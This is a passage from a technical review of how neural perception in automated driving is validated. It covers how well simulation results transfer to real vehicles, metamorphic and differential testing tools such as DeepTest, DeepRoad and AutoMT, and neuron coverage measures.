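| Camera network, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
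| Lidar system, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

Simulation produced both kinds of error for the same camera network. Every simulated failure on the hard course was a false alarm, and every simulated pass in the unfamiliar room was false confidence. A tester therefore could not have corrected both by making the pass mark uniformly stricter or more lenient.

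Results on the hard course also suggest that the simulated images caused the network's failures. The network still failed all five runs when it steered the real car, with its real wheels and motor, from simulated images. It did better with real images. For the lidar system, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested the cause by giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, as the simulated one did, and the typical distance between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. Errors in obstacle detection had therefore caused the real car's failures, and they had not shown up in simulation because the simulator's lidar data was clean.

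Image similarity was consistent with the verdicts here. In scenes with obstacles, SSIM against the real camera was 0.21 for the simulator and 0.93 for mixed reality. The mean lidar error fell from about 11 cm to 4 cm. These gains are partly built in, because most of a mixed-reality image is the real camera image. The method also needs the real car in the real place, so it loses much of what makes simulation attractive.

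There were few runs, so the difference between two and four failures in eight could easily be chance. The lidar detector was not a neural network, so only the camera results apply directly to learned perception. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems, but of a different magnitude, with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators, though they tested neither.

### Similar outputs, different evidence

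Testers could compare simulated and real images and skip most of the real drives if similar images reliably led to correct verdicts. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026, preprint) checked a related assumption, that a network uses similar evidence when images look alike and lead to similar outputs.

One study used 96 photographs from KITTI and the matching frames of Virtual KITTI 2, which reproduces some of KITTI's drives with the same camera path. Ten image generators each produced a synthetic counterpart for every photograph, starting from a map that marks which pixels are road, building, sky and so on. Three networks with fixed weights processed the images. One predicts a steering value, one marks the drivable area and one marks lane lines. With 96 photographs, ten generators and three networks, there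 were 2,880 comparisons.

For steering, output agreement was exp(−|θ_real − θ_syn| / 0.2), where θ is the predicted steering value. One pair scored 0.94, so the two predictions differed by about 0.012. For the drivable area, agreement was the intersection over union (IoU) of the two marked areas. Lane lines had their own matching score.

To identify the decisive evidence, Safaei and colleagues used an optimiser to find the smallest alteration to each image that moved the network's output by at least 80% of a target change of 0.1. They averaged the alterations over a grid of 16 by 16 cells and calculated D as above. In a second version, they averaged the map over the cells of each class, such as road or pole, so that a person could see what had changed.

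The two frames in pair 0006_000150 look broadly similar, but road, sidewalk, poles and traffic signs had less weight for the lane-line network in the synthetic image, while buildings, terrain, sky and "rider" had more. The mean squared change over the classes was 0.000025, or a typical change of 0.005 per class. The lane-line detector's shift from road towards sky deserves a closer look. The gain for "rider" was the largest but is the least reliable, because that class covers only a few cells.

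Safaei and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between output agreement and D across all the pairs. Better pairs have higher output agreement and lower D, so the correlation would be strongly negative if the two measures matched closely. It was +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. For steering, pairs with better output agreement therefore tended to have slightly worse agreement in evidence. Distances between internal features and a learned measure of visual similarity were also only weakly related to D, with no correlation larger than 0.22 in size.

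On 60 pairs from two further scenes, the correlations with output agreement were close to zero. Appearance carried some information only for the drivable-area network, where SSIM and D had a correlation of −0.41.

A weak correlation could also mean that D measures nothing useful. To test this, Safaei and colleagues trained two copies of the steering network on images with a small patch in one corner. For the first copy, the patch's brightness determined the steering value. For the second, the patch was uninformative, so the network had to use the road. On 60 test images, they set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network. The first copy's evidence map was concentrated on the patch, at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, and its D from the original was about twice that of the second copy. This shows that, at least for steering, the method can detect when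 a network gets the right answer by relying on the wrong part of the image. A similar experiment did not work for the other two networks.

Safaei and colleagues limit their claims to these ten generators, three networks and 96 pairs, which come from only three scenes. They make no claim about other sensors, video or the safety of the planned path. They would question a simulated result if D were large, but would not accept a small D as evidence that the system is safe. When they computed the evidence maps by a second method, the two methods' rankings of the pairs agreed closely for the drivable area (correlation 0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). For the steering and lane-line networks, what the output appeared to depend on therefore varied with the method used.

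The synthetic images were also rather poor substitutes. Average output agreement was 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for the drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines, so most pairs would have failed an ordinary comparison of outputs. The appearance scores compared each generated image with its Virtual KITTI counterpart, not with the photograph. The experiment shows that similar outputs and similar evidence do not always occur together. How often they diverge in a good simulator, or in a pedestrian detector, is still unknown.

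### Counting failures on a small robot

A more direct approach is to run the same tests in simulation and on hardware and count the passes and failures in each. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) did this in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* with a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that followed a taped track with no traffic or pedestrians.

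A neural network steers the robot from camera images. The tests added patches of noise to those images, and a run failed if the robot left the track. The researchers tried 600 noise patterns in simulation, then chose 30 that had caused a failure and 30 that had not. They ran each of these 60 patterns once on the robot and compared the result with two simulated runs, which gave 120 comparisons.

| | Robot failed | Robot stayed on track |
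|---|---|---|
| Simulation failed | 58 | 3 |
| Simulation passed | 28 | 31 |

Precision was 0.95 (58/61) and recall was 0.67 (58/86). The 28 missed failures are comparisons, so they may involve as few as 14 different noise patterns.

Recall depends on how the researchers chose the sample. They took equal numbers of simulated failures and passes, whereas a typical set of their noise patterns caused failures in 70% of cases. With that mix and the same error rates, recall would be about 0.82. The share of simulated passes that failed on the robot does not depend on the mix in this way. It was 28 of 59, or 47%, which is worrying because it means a simulated pass correctly predicted a pass on the robot only slightly more than half the time.

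Some of that is due to the tracks rather than the sensors. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter bends, which left the robot less room to recover. Sohail and colleagues chose different shapes on purpose to see whether the noise patterns worked on more than one track, so it is impossible to say how many of the 28 misses came from camera noise, lighting or friction and how many came from a harder course. Patterns that caused an early failure in simulation also tended to cause one on the robot, with a correlation of 0.62, so severity did transfer to some extent.

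### What a positive validation would need

The robot's simulator was reliable for finding noise patterns worth trying on the hardware, since 95% of its alarms were real, but not for clearing a pattern as harmless. A validation therefore has to begin with a stated claim that includes the network, the conditions and the decision that the simulation will support. For the pedestrian crossing, the claim might be that in daylight on dry roads, if this version of the network passes the simulated approach, the real car fails the same approach in at most 1% of cases.

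Testers also need paired real and simulated data that suit the claim. For a claim about detections, they can record a real approach, rebuild the scene in simulation with the same camera path and compare the network's outputs image by image. A claim about stopping also requires real drives. The real and simulated tests need the same network, the same pass rule and matching scenes, and testers must not reuse the recordings they used to tune the simulator. If the claim is about stopping for children, the real drives will use a dummy for safety. The result then holds for dummies, and testers still have to argue that the network responds to children in the same way.

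The pairs should include cases close to the pass mark as well as easy ones. If the car stops 9 m short of the child, a slightly late detection won't change whether it passes, so the simulated and real results will agree even if the simulator is poor.

Last comes an error bound. If n independent real runs, all of which passed in simulation, produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the real failure rate among such runs is

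p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Five runs without a failure, as in the camera network's easy course, give a 95% confidence upper bound of 45% on the failure rate. Lowering that bound below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, and below 1% takes 299. Images taken thirty times a second during one approach do not count as separate runs, because they share the same light, road and pedestrian.

Where the claim concerns an average, simulation can make a few real runs go further. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention Sim2Val, a method based on control variates, a statistical technique that corrects a small real sample with a large simulated one:

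estimate = R + β (S_all − S_paired)

R is the average in the real runs, S_paired the average in their simulated counterparts, and S_all the average over a much larger set of simulated runs. The factor β reflects how strongly real results follow simulated ones. Suppose the car stops 3.0 m short of the pedestrian on average in 20 real runs and 3.4 m short in the paired simulations, while 2,000 simulated runs average 3.2 m. With β = 1, the estimate is 2.8 m. A constant error in the simulator does not affect the estimate, but simulated results must rise and fall with the real ones, and the real runs must represent the conditions in the claim.

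Any such bound applies only to the version of the network that the testers used. After retraining, the testers have to repeat at least some of the pairs, because differences between simulation and reality may affect the new network even if they did not affect the old one.

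## Testing without labels: metamorphic and differential testing

Recordings from real roads have no ground truth until somebody labels them. Metamorphic and differential testing avoid the need for labels by comparing outputs with each other. Metamorphic testing compares one system's outputs on two or more related inputs, while differential testing compares the outputs of two or more systems on the same input.

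### Programs whose correct output nobody knows

T. Y. Chen and two colleagues introduced metamorphic testing in 1998 for conventional programs that have an oracle problem, meaning that testers have no practical way to check whether the output is correct. For example, if a search engine returns 50,000 pages for a query, nobody can check that they are the right ones. But a tester can add a second search term and run the query again. Every page that matches both terms also matches the first, so the new results should all appear among the old ones. If they don't, the tester has found a fault without knowing the correct list.

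Compilers, which translate source code into a form that a computer can run, have the same problem. If a tester adds lines that never execute to a program and recompiles it, the program should produce the same results. Metamorphic testing has revealed previously unknown faults in GCC and LLVM, two mature and widely used compilers.

For a program f, an input x and a transformation T, a metamorphic relation R is a property that must hold between the two outputs:

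R(f(x), f(T(x)))

For a program that calculates sines, the transformation T could add 2π to the input x, and the relation R would require equal outputs. If T changes the sign of x, R requires outputs of opposite sign. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the relation as an implication: if two inputs are related in a stated way, their outputs must also be related in a stated way.

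To test a pedestrian detector, the tester starts with a source case, such as an unlabelled photograph of a crossing in sunshine, and stores the boxes the network returns. She then adds fog to the photograph to create the follow-up case, runs the network again, and compares the two sets of boxes. If the relation requires every pedestrian to keep a box within 50 cm of the old position, a lost box is a violation.

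Some relations need several follow-up cases. In *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Luu and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the shortest distance between two places. The distance from A to B can't exceed the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B, so one source case needs two follow-ups.

If the relation holds for a correct system, a violation proves that at least one output is wrong. It doesn't show which one, and both may be wrong, as *Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) points out. A pass doesn't prove that either output is right, because a network that misses the pedestrian in both sunshine and fog also passes.

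### Relations for perception

| Type of relation | Follow-up case | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged output | The same scene in rain, fog or different light | The same objects, or the same steering angle, within a tolerance |
| Predictable change | The image mirrored, shifted or slightly rotated | Boxes that move by the calculated amount |
| Object insertion | The same scene with another road user | The old boxes and one new box |
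| Consistency over time | The next image in the recording | Boxes that move no further than a real road user could |
| Consistency between sensors | Lidar data from the same moment | Matching positions for objects that both sensors can detect |

Geometric relations are the easiest to state exactly. Mirroring an image of width W moves a point at horizontal position u to W − u. If the image is 1280 pixels wide, a box that runs from 300 to 360 must run from 920 to 980 after mirroring. Ahuja and colleagues describe a standard image classifier that recognises a white shark but labels the mirrored picture "washbasin".

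They also suggest turning images upside down, but a violation there would matter little because a car's camera will hardly ever record an upside-down street. Even mirroring has side effects in traffic, since it moves oncoming cars to the other side of the road and reverses the writing on signs. The change of side might be useful to a tester with German recordings and a British ODD, but the reversed writing would not.

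For consistency over time, a pedestrian who walks at 1.5 m/s moves 5 cm between two images at 30 images a second, so a box that jumps two metres is wrong in at least one of them. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *AI-Augmented Metamorphic Testing for Comprehensive Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose comparing averages over a window of images instead of single outputs:

|S̄(x) − S̄(x′)| ≤ ε

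Here S̄ is the average output over the window, x is the original sequence and x′ is the altered one. Averaging prevents a test from failing because of one odd image, but it can also hide a serious error. In a window of ten images, a 20° steering error in one image shifts the average by only 2°.

Testers can check relations over time and between sensors on unaltered recordings, which avoids the question of whether an altered image is realistic. They still have to exclude exceptions before counting a difference as a violation. For example, a pedestrian may walk behind a van between two images, or lidar may detect someone the camera can't record in the dark.

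### Random points around a road

Liu and colleagues credit Zhou and Sun with finding previously unknown faults in the perception software of Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. Zhou and Sun combined a metamorphic relation with fuzzing, which means feeding random data to a program.

Apollo processes lidar data in several steps. A filter uses a detailed map to keep only the points within the roads and junctions, which Baidu calls the region of interest. A neural network then groups the remaining points into obstacles, and the next step draws a box around each one. Zhou and Sun tested these three steps but not the later ones, which track obstacles from one frame to the next.

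Their relation follows from the purpose of the filter. Let O be the set of obstacles that Apollo detects in a frame, and O′ the set it detects after somebody adds a few points outside the region of interest. Every obstacle in the first set should also be in the second:

O ⊆ O′

In other words, an insect 100 m away and nowhere near the road should not make a pedestrian in front of the car disappear.

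The frames came from real drives that Baidu recorded one morning in September 2017. In each of three experiments, Zhou and Sun drew 1,000 frames at random and ran the software on them. They then scattered 10, 100 or 1,000 points at random outside the region of interest, at heights within the range of the original points, and ran the software again. They counted the obstacles in both outputs instead of matching the boxes, to keep the comparison simple.

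| Points added | Pairs of frames | Pairs with fewer obstacles after the addition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 27 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 1,000 | 121 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 335 (33.5%) |

A frame normally contained more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition increased it by less than 1%. Obstacles of every class disappeared, cars most often, followed by pedestrians, cyclists and objects of unknown type. In one frame, 10 extra points were enough to remove a pedestrian from the output. In another, 1,000 points removed three cars. Zhou and Sun reported the fault to Baidu on 10 March 2018. Nine days later the Apollo team confirmed that it could happen and suggested training the network on altered data. (An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in between, but it ran different software, so the result has no direct bearing on that crash.)

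A lower count proves a violation, because a set that contains all the old obstacles can't be smaller than the old set. An equal count doesn't rule one out, since the software could stop detecting a pedestrian and report a ghost object elsewhere. The relation may therefore have failed in more pairs than the table shows.

The counts are weaker evidence about danger, and 2.7% is not the probability that ten stray points will hide a real obstacle from the car. Without labels, nobody knows whether an obstacle that disappeared was real. It may have been a false detection that the software was right to drop, or two people standing close together may have merged into one box. Apollo's output would still have depended on points it should have ignored, but the car would not necessarily have been less safe. The percentages also refer to frames, and a frame with twenty obstacles has more chances to lose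 one than a frame with two. Tracking might have compensated for an obstacle missing from a single frame.

None of the three experiments repeated a frame without adding points, so some violations could come from software that gives slightly different results on identical data, although this would not explain the rise from 2.7% to 33.5%. The test also does not locate the fault. If the filter had worked as Baidu describes, the network would have received the same points both times. Either some added points got through, or a later step used data that the filter should have removed.

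### Rain, fog and snow on recorded roads

Most metamorphic tests of automated driving alter camera images. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three networks from the Udacity competition that predict a steering angle from images. They shifted, enlarged, sheared, rotated or blurred recorded images, changed their brightness or contrast, and added artificial fog and rain. They also searched for combinations of these changes that increased neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the test images activate.

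The simplest relation would require the same steering angle before and after the change. But a car can usually take a bend safely at slightly different angles, so Tian and colleagues used a looser one:

(θ_label − θ_altered)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θ_label is the human label for the original image, θ_altered is the network's prediction for the altered image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The factor λ sets the tolerance. This relation needs labels, but one label can serve for any number of altered copies.

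Tian and colleagues counted 6,339 errors with λ = 5. They checked these by hand and judged 130, about 2%, to be false alarms. However, 4,112 of the errors, almost two thirds, came from one network, Rambo, in artificial fog.

The tolerance also depends on the network's accuracy, so a less accurate network gets an easier test. The outputs run from −1 to 1, where 1 stands for 25°. When λ is 5, Rambo's reported error of 0.05 allows a deviation of √0.25 = 0.5, or 12.5°, and Epoch's error of 0.10 allows almost 18°. Both limits are much wider than the 2.5° that Haq and colleagues used in their offline tests.

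*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) criticized the images as unrealistic. The artificial fog looked like a dimmed photograph with smoke mixed in, and the rain was lines drawn over the scene, whereas real rain wets the camera and blurs the picture. If an image is unrealistic, the tester can't tell whether the network or the test caused the error.

DeepRoad uses a generative adversarial network, in which one part produces images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Zhang and colleagues trained it on Udacity's sunny roads and on 1,000 frames each of heavy snow and hard rain from YouTube videos. The network then redrew the Udacity images in snow or rain. The driving model's steering angle for each redrawn image had to stay within a fixed tolerance of its angle for the original, so the test needed no labels.

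| Network | Snow, changes above 10° | Snow, above 40° | Rain, above 10° | Rain, above 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn's results in rain are odd. Every change above 10° was also above 40°, although the recorded steering angles in the Udacity data stay within 25° of straight ahead, according to Tian and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it doesn't use earlier predictions. Another possible explanation is that Autumn begins by calculating how things move from one image to the next, while DeepRoad redraws each image separately. If the rain looks different in each frame, the calculated motion could be meaningless, and many of Autumn's violations would then come from a flicker that real rain doesn't produce.

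Zhang and colleagues judged the realism of their generated images by eye, and many of the images keep the shape of the road and trees. But the researchers had removed YouTube frames showing windscreen wipers, so the generator had no examples of wipers, which are a common sight in hard rain.

Engineers can also use failed cases for training. Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch on some of their altered images, and its error on other images with the same effects fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. This doesn't show that Epoch would steer better in real fog. Retraining also makes artificial fog less useful as a test, because the network has learned to handle that effect.

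### Choosing the tolerance

The number of violations depends heavily on the tolerance the tester chooses. In DeepTest, the number of rain errors fell from 6,133 to 741 to 63 as the tolerance λ rose from 1 to 5 to 10. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with 75 new relations and 5,615 road images. They counted a violation when a measure of the change in steering exceeded a threshold. For Chauffeur, the average violation rate was 37.8% at a threshold of 0.01, 22.0% at 0.02, 7.3% at 0.05 and 0.4% at 0.2. Liu and colleagues used 0.02 by default because an earlier study had found it a fair compromise between sensitivity and reliability.

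A count such as "thousands of erroneous behaviours" therefore means little without the tolerance used. Comparisons between networks depend less on the tolerance. In the DeepRoad experiment, Autumn had the most violations and Rwightman the fewest at all four tolerances, in both snow and rain.

For a pedestrian detector, the driving task can determine how much the output may change in a metamorphic test. A relation based on the crossing requirements would allow a box to shift by 10 cm in fog, but would fail a network that stops detecting the pedestrian for half a second. The limit is less obvious for an end-to-end steering network, because the effect of an error in the steering angle depends on the speed, the road and how long the error lasts.

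### Adding objects to a recorded scene

A tester who adds an object to a recording knows where it is, so she has ground truth for that object even if the rest of the scene is unlabeled. Dreossi and colleagues inserted vehicles of different sizes into road images to test networks that detect and classify them, as Deng, Zheng and colleagues report in *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2020).

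The weakest relation, which Ahuja and colleagues describe, requires the detector to find more objects after the addition, provided that the new object doesn't overlap any old one. Counting has the same weakness here as in the Apollo experiment, because the count would still go up if the detector missed the new car and reported two objects that aren't there. A stricter relation requires the detector to put a box at the new car's position and keep all the old boxes in place.

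Many driving systems combine camera and lidar data before they detect objects. If a tester adds a cyclist only to the camera image, the lidar data will still show an empty road, and an error in the output may come from that contradiction. *MultiTest* (2024) describes a tool that uses virtual sensors to insert the same object into both kinds of data, then applies metamorphic relations to the original and altered scenes. The tool also works with camera-only and lidar-only detectors.

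In *Generate Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested systems in which several cars share lidar data by radio, so that one car can learn about a pedestrian whom only another can detect. This makes the problem harder, because an added object has to look right from every car.

To add an object, the tool V2XGen first separates the road surface from everything else and looks for positions on the road from every viewpoint. It rejects a position if the new object's box would overlap an existing one, or if the object would be at least 90% hidden from every cooperating car. Then it traces virtual laser beams from each car to the object and adds the points where they hit. Finally, it deletes the points that the object would hide and the parts of the object that other things would hide.

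The last step matters for the relation as well as for realism. If the tester inserts a van in front of a pedestrian and the detector stops reporting her, the detector may be behaving correctly, because the van can hide her from the sensors. This would count as a failure under a relation that requires all the original boxes to remain. As with labelled data, the tester has to decide when to leave hidden people out of the comparison.

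### Relations from traffic rules

DeepTest and DeepRoad cover only changes that should leave the output much the same. Deng and colleagues used traffic rules to define relations in which the car should react. Their tool accepts a sentence such as "if a pedestrian appears on the roadside, the car should slow down by at least 30%". It identifies the object and the expected reaction, alters the road images, and checks the predicted speeds or steering angles.

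They used seven such rules to produce 3,846 new images from 942 originals, and found 2,184, 1,314 and 941 abnormal predictions in three networks. The traffic rules contain fewer numbers than the relations. For example, a New South Wales handbook tells drivers to slow down and prepare to stop when pedestrians are close to the road, but gives no percentage for the reduction in speed.

*AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automates the process with large language models, starting from 38 rules from Germany and 72 from California. Several language models turn each rule into a relation with three parts: the type of road, the change to the scene and the expected reaction. For example, if the test adds a red light as the car approaches an intersection, the car should slow down. A further check picks the version that best fits the rule.

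AutoMT then uses an image-interpreting model to describe a recorded scene and selects a relation that suits the scene. An image editor adds the object or changes the weather, and a video generator turns the edited image into a short sequence. The networks under test predict the car's speed and steering angle for both the original and the altered sequence.

Three experts in metamorphic testing rated the relations, and more than 93% of their ratings were favourable. The exceptions include rules that seem sensible but are wrong at some speeds. One rule requires the car to slow down at a new 50 km/h sign, but a car already driving at 40 km/h does not need to. Another requires the car to keep its current speed at a green light, which is wrong if it is standing still. AutoMT checks the car's speed before it selects a relation, which is meant to avoid such cases.

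Making the images was harder. Only 40.7% of the German follow-up cases and 47.9% of the Californian ones passed the automatic validity checks. For relations that experts wrote by hand, the pass rates were 50.4% in Germany and 38.8% in California. Most rejected cases failed because the requested change didn't show up properly in the image. The language model that described the scenes and selected the relations also did part of the checking, so its mistakes could affect both steps.

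Six networks violated AutoMT's relations in 9% to 28% of cases and the experts' handwritten relations in 5% to 16%. Part of the difference arises because AutoMT made 46 kinds of change, including a collision ahead and a dust storm, while the experts made 9. But all six networks predict speed and steering directly, so if one fails to slow down for an added pedestrian, the test doesn't show whether it failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them and didn't slow down.

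### Changes that invalidate the test

Researchers at a Fraunhofer centre in Maryland tested the software of a simulated drone by rotating its surroundings. The drone should fly and land the same way whether an obstacle course faces north or east, but in some orientations it had trouble landing. The researchers had rotated every object in the scene except the sun, so in those orientations a shadow fell on the landing pad.

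The two scenes were therefore not equivalent, and the relation didn't apply. The failure was still worth finding, because real landing pads have shadows too. The researchers fitted a vision sensor less sensitive to light. But a tester who trusted the relation would have looked for an error in how the drone handled directions.

Image changes can break a relation in the same way. DeepTest rotated images by up to 30° and enlarged them by up to six times, and the original steering angle can't be right for all of the resulting images. Tian and colleagues therefore kept a simple change only if the network's average error on the changed images stayed close to its error on the originals. This filter removes many invalid tests, but it can also remove valid ones. If a network does badly on every slightly darkened image, its average error rises and the filter discards those images.

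Training a second network can help separate the two explanations. Ahuja and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits, and it recognised 99.3% of them. Its accuracy on rotated digits fell to 57.0% at the strongest setting, 90°. A second network, trained on rotated digits as well, reached 98.5% on them. The first network's failures were therefore not due to missing information in the rotated images. This check works less well for generated weather, because a network can learn to recognise the generator's quirks.

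The more common check is to ask people. Deng and colleagues showed their images and results to 64 drivers on a crowdsourcing site, and most drivers considered most of the abnormal predictions meaningful. Liang and colleagues asked 15 licensed drivers about 118 pairs of sequences that had already passed AutoMT's automatic checks. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for realism was 3.61, and 64.5% of the pairs scored above neutral. Drivers complained about blurred scenes and trees that disappeared when the editor added pedestrians.

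The same drivers also judged whether the network's reaction was reasonable.

| | Drivers saw a problem | Drivers saw no problem |
|---|---|---|
| Relation violated | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Relation satisfied | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The relations' verdicts matched the drivers' in 66.2% of cases. Random verdicts with the same proportions would match in about 50%, so the relations were somewhat informative. A third of the violations looked harmless to the drivers. In one, the car kept its speed when the scene turned snowy, which the drivers considered safe. The relations also missed about four in ten of the problems that the drivers saw. In one of these, the car slowed down for an added red light, as the relation required, but the drivers expected it to stop. The drivers often disagreed among themselves, so their verdicts are an uncertain standard.

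Human perception could also set the limit on how strongly a tester may alter an image. A tester could show people the same crossing in increasingly thick fog and note when they begin to miss the pedestrian. A lost detection in thinner fog than this would count as a violation, while in thicker fog the relation would no longer apply. The limit would depend on the viewing time, since a person who can study a still picture will find more than a driver who has half a second.

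Testers can use such a limit to decide when the model should give the same answer for two images. The limit doesn't make the car safe in thicker fog, where the car has to slow down or stop whether or not a person could have spotted the pedestrian.

### Comparing several networks

Differential testing also began with conventional software. To test a compiler, engineers compile one program with several compilers, run the compiled versions and investigate any difference in their output. They don't need to know the correct output in advance or alter the input, so the same method can test perception systems on new road recordings.

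According to Ahuja and colleagues, DeepXplore (Pei and colleagues, 2017) was the first tool to apply this idea to deep neural networks. It gradually changes an input until several networks disagree about it. Its test data included photographs, handwritten digits and Udacity's driving videos. Deng and colleagues note that images altered this way may not be realistic. A tester can avoid this by running the networks on ordinary recordings and selecting the images on which they disagree.

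Suppose three detectors process an hour of unlabelled driving, and in one image two of them report a pedestrian and the third doesn't. At least one detector is wrong, but the majority isn't necessarily right, since both may have mistaken a poster for a person. A human still has to look at the image, although labelling a few hundred disagreements takes far less time than labelling more than 100,000 images.

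The main weakness of differential testing is that networks can share errors. If each of three detectors misses 2% of pedestrians, and their misses are independent, all three miss the same person in 0.0008% of cases. But suppose half of each detector's misses are the same firefighters in protective clothing, who were absent from the training data all three share. All three then miss at least 1% of pedestrians, more than a thousand times as many as independence would suggest, and comparing their outputs reveals none of these misses. Using different network designs doesn't solve this if the networks learn from the same images and labels. Detectors that are trained on separate data sets or use different sensors are more likely to disagree, but many developers start from the same public data sets.

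Developers can also compare the old and new versions of one system. Yousefizadeh and colleagues do this with CoCoMagic, a tool that combines differential and metamorphic testing. They point out that a difference between versions may be harmless or even an improvement, so comparing outputs isn't enough. CoCoMagic therefore searches for scenarios in which one version violates a metamorphic relation much more severely than the other. On Interfuser, a driving system that runs in the CARLA simulator, CoCoMagic found more distinct and severe differences than simpler search methods did.

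For example, a developer could add a pedestrian to a scenario and find that the old version slows from 30 to 15 km/h while the new one slows only to 28. The update has probably made the system worse in that situation. If neither version slows down, comparing them shows no difference, and only the metamorphic relation reveals the fault.

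## Coverage measured inside the network

Unlabelled recordings are cheap, so a team that uses metamorphic or differential testing could keep testing almost indefinitely. To decide when it has tested enough, it needs an adequacy criterion, such as code coverage for conventional software. Since 2017, researchers have proposed dozens of similar criteria that measure coverage inside a neural network.

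### Coverage of ordinary code

Suppose a conventional program contains this rule:

brake if A and (B or C)

A means a pedestrian is ahead, B means the gap is under 20 m, and C means the car is travelling faster than 50 km/h.

Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests execute. One test in which the car brakes executes every statement here. Branch coverage also counts the outcome in which the car doesn't brake, so it takes two tests. If C is false in both tests, they would pass even if the programmer had forgotten C.

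Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes this gap. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

| Test | A | B | C | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C, and the outcome changes in each pair. Four of the eight possible combinations are therefore enough, and test 4 would expose the forgotten condition. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires MC/DC for programs whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

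Coverage is mainly useful for finding gaps in the tests. If no test has reached a branch, an engineer can read the code and work out which situation the tests left out. Full coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct.

### Counting active neurons

A toy network shows the difference between executing code and activating neurons. The network receives the average brightness of the left half of a picture, a, and of the right half, b, both between 0 and 1. Its hidden layer has four neurons, small units that combine the inputs and output zero if the result is negative:

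N1 = max(0, a − b)

N2 = max(0, b − a)

N3 = max(0, a + b − 1)

N4 = max(0, 0.5 − a − b)

| Picture (a, b) | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | Neurons active so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| (0.2, 0.6) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 4 |

The first picture executes all four lines, so one test achieves full statement coverage. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) observed the same in real networks. For most of those they tested, one randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

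They therefore proposed neuron coverage, which counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one input x in the test set T:

NC(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

N is the set of all neurons. The formula is printed in the paper with "for all" inputs, but the text makes clear that one input is enough. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage.

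The three toy pictures reach 75% coverage with a threshold of 0, 50% with a threshold of 0.25, and 25% with a threshold of 0.5. The tester chooses the threshold, so a coverage figure means little unless the threshold is also reported.

N4 stays inactive because none of the pictures is dark, and a tester who can read its formula knows to add a dark one. An inactive neuron in a real network is much harder to interpret, because nobody designed it for a purpose and it may not respond to anything a person could name.

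DeepXplore doesn't need such an interpretation. As it changes an input to make several networks disagree, it also tries to activate a neuron n that has been inactive so far. Each step increases

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x)

Here F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence in c, the class on which all the networks initially agreed, and the sum covers every network except j. The first two terms push network j to disagree with the others, and this disagreement serves as the oracle. The last term raises the neuron's output. The factors λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. For images, the tool may only change the overall brightness or alter small rectangles, for example to imitate dirt on the lens.

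Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, including three for steering a car. DeepXplore's inputs achieved 34.4% more neuron coverage on average than the same number of random inputs. In one example, a steering network outputs a left turn for a picture of a bend but a right turn for a slightly darker version of the same picture. The paper describes this as a crash into the guardrail, but the test used single pictures and did not simulate driving.

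Another of the paper's examples shows that the measure can miss untested combinations of features. A network that tells faces from cars might mistake a clown for a car because "nose" and "red" rarely occur together. An ordinary face activates the "nose" neuron and a red car activates the "red" one, so those two pictures cover both neurons without testing a red nose.

### Ranges, pairs and surprise

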